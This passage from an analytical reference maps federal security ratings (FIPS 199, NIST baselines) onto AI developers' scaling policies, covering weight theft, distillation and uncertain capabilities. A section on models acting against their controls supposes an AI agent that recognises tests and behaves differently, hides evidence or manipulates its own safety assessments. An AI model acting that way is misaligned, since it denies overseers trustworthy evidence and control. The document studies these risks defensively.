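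The three agencies have an argument for treating distillation as an ordinary security problem. They say the Chinese companies gained "unauthorized access" by sending requests through gray-market proxies, which hid the requests' origin and got around regional restrictions. Federal law defines confidentiality as preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure, including protection of proprietary information. NIST (2025) also counts model extraction, in which an attacker sends queries to learn a model's weights or architecture, as a loss of confidential information.

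That argument works for a company that lies about its location. It is weaker for a customer who is authorized to use the model and only breaks a rule about how to use its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, but distillation isn't itself illegal. The developer also meant the customer to see each answer, so it is hard to identify an unauthorized disclosure. Model extraction doesn't fit well either, because a company can distill a model without learning its weights.

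NIST has partly acknowledged the gap. Its list of attacks on generative AI adds a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", to the usual three of disrupting a system, corrupting it and extracting private information. The new category covers getting around a developer's restrictions on a model's output, for example with a jailbreak. Someone who distills a model by asking it thousands of ordinary questions may not need to get around those restrictions.

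The agencies' advice shows why a higher confidentiality rating wouldn't solve the problem. They want developers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and to share their findings with other companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would get a deliberately worse answer, so the developer would give up some reliability to protect its model's abilities. A developer has to weigh such deployment safeguards separately from its security baseline.

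### What other models already offer

The harm from stealing a model depends on what else people can use. Let M be the set of models already available to a would-be attacker, and H(M) the harm that person could do with them. The extra harm from stealing model m is

Δ(m) = H(M ∪ {m}) − H(M)

If anyone can already download an equally capable model, Δ(m) is close to zero.

Federal officials can follow the same reasoning, because they rate the harm they could expect from a loss, and disclosing something everyone already knows does little harm. The argument also affects only the confidentiality rating, so separate ratings would keep a developer from citing another company's release to justify weakening all its security.

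The confidentiality rating can change even when the developer's own system has not. NIST advises reviewing ratings every three years or after a significant change to the system, but a rival's release would not trigger either review. A developer would have to review its ratings whenever a comparable model became public.

A harder problem arises when two companies hold equally dangerous models. Stealing either model would do great harm while both are secure, but once one leaks, stealing the other adds almost no further harm. If each company expects the other's model to leak, both can give their own weights a low confidentiality rating, and the resulting weak security makes a leak more likely. Federal agencies rarely face this problem, because a leak of one agency's medical records doesn't make another agency's records less sensitive.

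Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also treats total risk as depending on several developers. Google applies similar reasoning to deployment as well as security. If another company's public model is as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. Both companies are right to consider other models, but a developer that rates only the extra harm from its own model can overlook the harm all the models could do together. The federal method has no body that rates several organizations' assets jointly.

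### Uncertain and changing capabilities

An agency usually knows what kind of information a system will hold, such as payroll records, before building it, and can judge how sensitive that information is without running experiments. An AI developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests can miss some of its abilities. Google warns that other people may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than its own evaluators do, so it tries to test models with the extra software and computing power that people are likely to add. Automated AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect anyone else to put in significantly more effort there than it does, and it can use its own progress as evidence.

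A model's abilities can also change after the tests. Google compares versions of a model after each round of post-training, the training that follows the main run. Before releasing a new version, it repeats the full assessment only if that version is meaningfully more capable and could undermine the reasons for accepting the earlier one. This rule covers changes that Google makes, but a thief could train a stolen copy further. NIST notes that attackers may try to undo the training that suppresses a model's harmful abilities. A developer that rated the weights by the released model's behavior would therefore rate them too low.

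Agencies can handle uncertainty by giving a system a provisional rating and revising it later. A developer could likewise give a new model a provisional rating based on the most dangerous abilities it might plausibly have. Anthropic took a similar approach when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, D the expected harm that stronger security would prevent if it has, and C the cost of that security in the same units. Stronger security is worthwhile if

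pD > C

If D is 50 times as large as C, the developer should strengthen its security once p exceeds 2 percent. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the formula shows why a developer might protect a model that is probably harmless.

Federal impact ratings also don't account for uncertainty about whether a system is dangerous. Agencies leave the likelihood of a breach out of the rating and consider it later. But an AI developer is unsure whether its model is dangerous at all, and a rating of "high" doesn't show whether the chance is 3 percent or close to 100. If a small chance is enough for the top rating, every new frontier model may soon have one, and the rating will no longer help anyone decide which models to protect first.

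Better tests would help, but developers don't yet know exactly which tests they need. In version 3.1 of its policy (April 2026), Anthropic said it could not specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. This is one reason it moved from fixed safety levels to case-by-case arguments. A developer using the federal method would face the same problem and need to record its doubts beside each rating.

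### Permanent losses

A developer can fix a jailbreak or replace altered weights with a clean copy, but it can't take back stolen weights. FIPS 199 mentions the duration of a loss only when it describes harm to an organization's work, so a month-long outage can rate higher than an hour-long one. Its definitions of harm to assets, finances and individuals don't distinguish permanent losses from temporary ones.

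This is the least serious of the seven failures, because agencies also hold secrets that they could never recover. If a criminal gang learns an informant's name from an investigative file, the agency can't make the name secret again. It therefore rates the file's confidentiality high and tries to prevent the leak. FIPS 199 also lets agencies add their own labels to the standard ratings. A developer could similarly mark an asset "permanent if stolen" without changing the scale.

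The label would affect how the developer spends its money. Backups and recovery plans limit the damage from tampering or an outage, but after weights are stolen, the developer can do little except find out what happened and warn people. It therefore benefits more from preventing theft than from planning to recover.

Strong security also has to be in place before a model becomes dangerous. Google says it may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold. This can work for deployment safeguards, since Google can delay the release until they are ready. Waiting is riskier for security, because someone may already have copied the weights by then. A thief could also take a checkpoint from just below the threshold and train it further.

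The theft of a model's weights may matter less with time, because a stolen model gives a thief little advantage once anyone can download a better one. A developer could estimate how long its weights will stay sensitive and review that estimate as other models improve, but it shouldn't choose its security on the assumption that this period will be short.

### Models that act against their controls

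Federal agencies rate information, which people and programs then use, but a running AI model can take actions of its own. In a footnote to FIPS 199, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could have their own ratings. NIST omits those ratings for simplicity, assuming that the ratings for the information already cover the worst case.

That assumption is reasonable for payroll software, which follows fixed instructions, but less safe for an AI agent that can write code, send messages and change settings. The agent might do more harm with its access than an outsider could by stealing or altering any single file the agent uses.

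The federal catalog has useful controls for treating the model as a possible insider. A developer can give the model only the access it needs, record what it does and keep it away from the systems that monitor it. Anthropic likewise plans internal logs that should reveal concerning behavior by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The developer could also rate the running model separately from the weights file, as the footnote in FIPS 199 suggests agencies could do for programs.

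Insider controls depend on independent people checking one another. If a developer uses two copies of the same model to approve an action, both may make the same mistake or pursue the same unwanted goal. Two human approvers may not be independent if they both rely on the model's advice. Background checks have no close equivalent for a model, so the developer has to rely largely on tests, and a capable model might recognize a test and behave differently during it.

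The model may also influence the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic warns that advanced models might do much of the research behind risk assessments and also be able to deceive people and hide evidence. It says developers should then apply very high standards and consider whether the models have manipulated the results. Federal assessors also have to worry about false records, but they seldom have to consider whether the asset they are rating helped write the assessment.

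More human review and tests by unrelated models would probably help protect a developer from a model working against it. However, none of the three federal impact ratings measures how likely this is, and RAND's attacker grades describe teams of people. A developer can record the danger in a federal security plan but needs other research to judge how serious it is.

### Who has to answer for the decision

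Federal agencies must categorize their systems. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the policies of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) require a minimum set of controls. According to NIST, OMB can also forbid agencies from tailoring particular controls. For each system, a senior authorizing official decides whether the agency should accept the risk of running it. One purpose of FIPS 199 is to help agencies report consistently to OMB and Congress on how well their security works.

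The contrast with AI developers is easy to exaggerate. An authorizing official works for the agency, which rates its own systems. Developers also have executives who accept risks, and some have legal duties in the EU or California. Making one named person responsible for a decision wouldn't make a company's judgment much more independent.

The larger difference is that an agency can't rewrite the standard when it becomes inconvenient. NIST must put changes to its baselines through public review. A developer that adopts the same baselines voluntarily can later drop them or replace them with its own. It may also decide for itself when to tell outsiders about a problem. Google, for example, says it aims to share relevant information with governments if Google itself finds that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

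Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards organizations could review developers' safety arguments under voluntary arrangements until third parties can rule on them. A federal baseline would give these reviewers definite requirements to check, but not the power to inspect a company or make it act on their findings.

### A repaired structure

A developer could deal with several of these failures by separating judgments that a single level combines. The structure below is this reference's own construction and reuses parts of the existing schemes. The developer would keep its capability thresholds. When a model reached one, or the developer couldn't rule this out, it would record three things for each important asset:

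- **Impact:** separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, with notes on how certain they are, whether a loss would be permanent and which public models are comparable
- **Attacker:** the strongest attacker the asset should withstand on RAND's scale, with a separate entry for the model itself
- **Assurance:** who has checked the controls, how recently and with how much access

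The impact ratings would determine the baseline, and the attacker would determine the overlay. Let B(c, i, a) be the baseline for the three ratings, R the controls that the developer removes with a written reason, and A(k) the controls that the overlay adds for attacker k. The developer would then need

(B(c, i, a) \ R) ∪ A(k)

Assurance isn't in the formula because it doesn't change which controls the asset needs. Like FedRAMP's Certification Classes, it describes how much evidence readers have. The formula would also exclude distillation and other harm through authorized use, so the developer would need to record its deployment safeguards separately.

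The entries below show how the record might look for Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cover only the weights. The impact ratings come from the weapons model in the earlier example, and the comparison with public models is an assumption.

| Entry | Weights of a model at the weapons threshold |
|---|---|
| Impact | High confidentiality, high integrity, low availability |
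| Permanence | Theft is permanent; the developer can undo tampering if it notices and has a clean copy |
| Public models | None gives similar help; review this after each major release |
| Attacker | All of OC2 and part of OC3, including insiders and well-resourced criminals |
| The model itself | No suitable grade; limit its access and review its actions |
| Assurance | Google's own security tests, with no promise to publish the results |
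| Baseline | NIST's high baseline, without up to 27 contingency items |
| Overlay | At least AC-3(2), two-person approval, and SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration |

The attacker entry follows Google's Security Level 2+, but the overlay is stricter because Google leaves measures like these two until level 3. If insiders are among the expected attackers, these measures are two of the most direct defenses. If Google listed the expected attackers and the controls together, it would have to add the measures to Level 2+ or explain why it didn't.

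The comparison is weakest on the choice of which attackers to defend against. Google considers only thieves who would use the model themselves, while another developer might worry that a more capable group would publish the weights, and so prepare for all of OC3 or even OC4. Both developers could give the weights the same impact ratings, so the ratings can't determine which attackers to prepare for. RAND's scale can't either, because it describes what attackers at each level can do but not which ones will target a particular model.

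A developer that wanted cheaper security could therefore choose to defend against a weaker attacker and still follow every later step correctly. A government agency with intelligence about likely thieves could challenge that choice, but most outside auditors would know little more about those thieves than the developer does.
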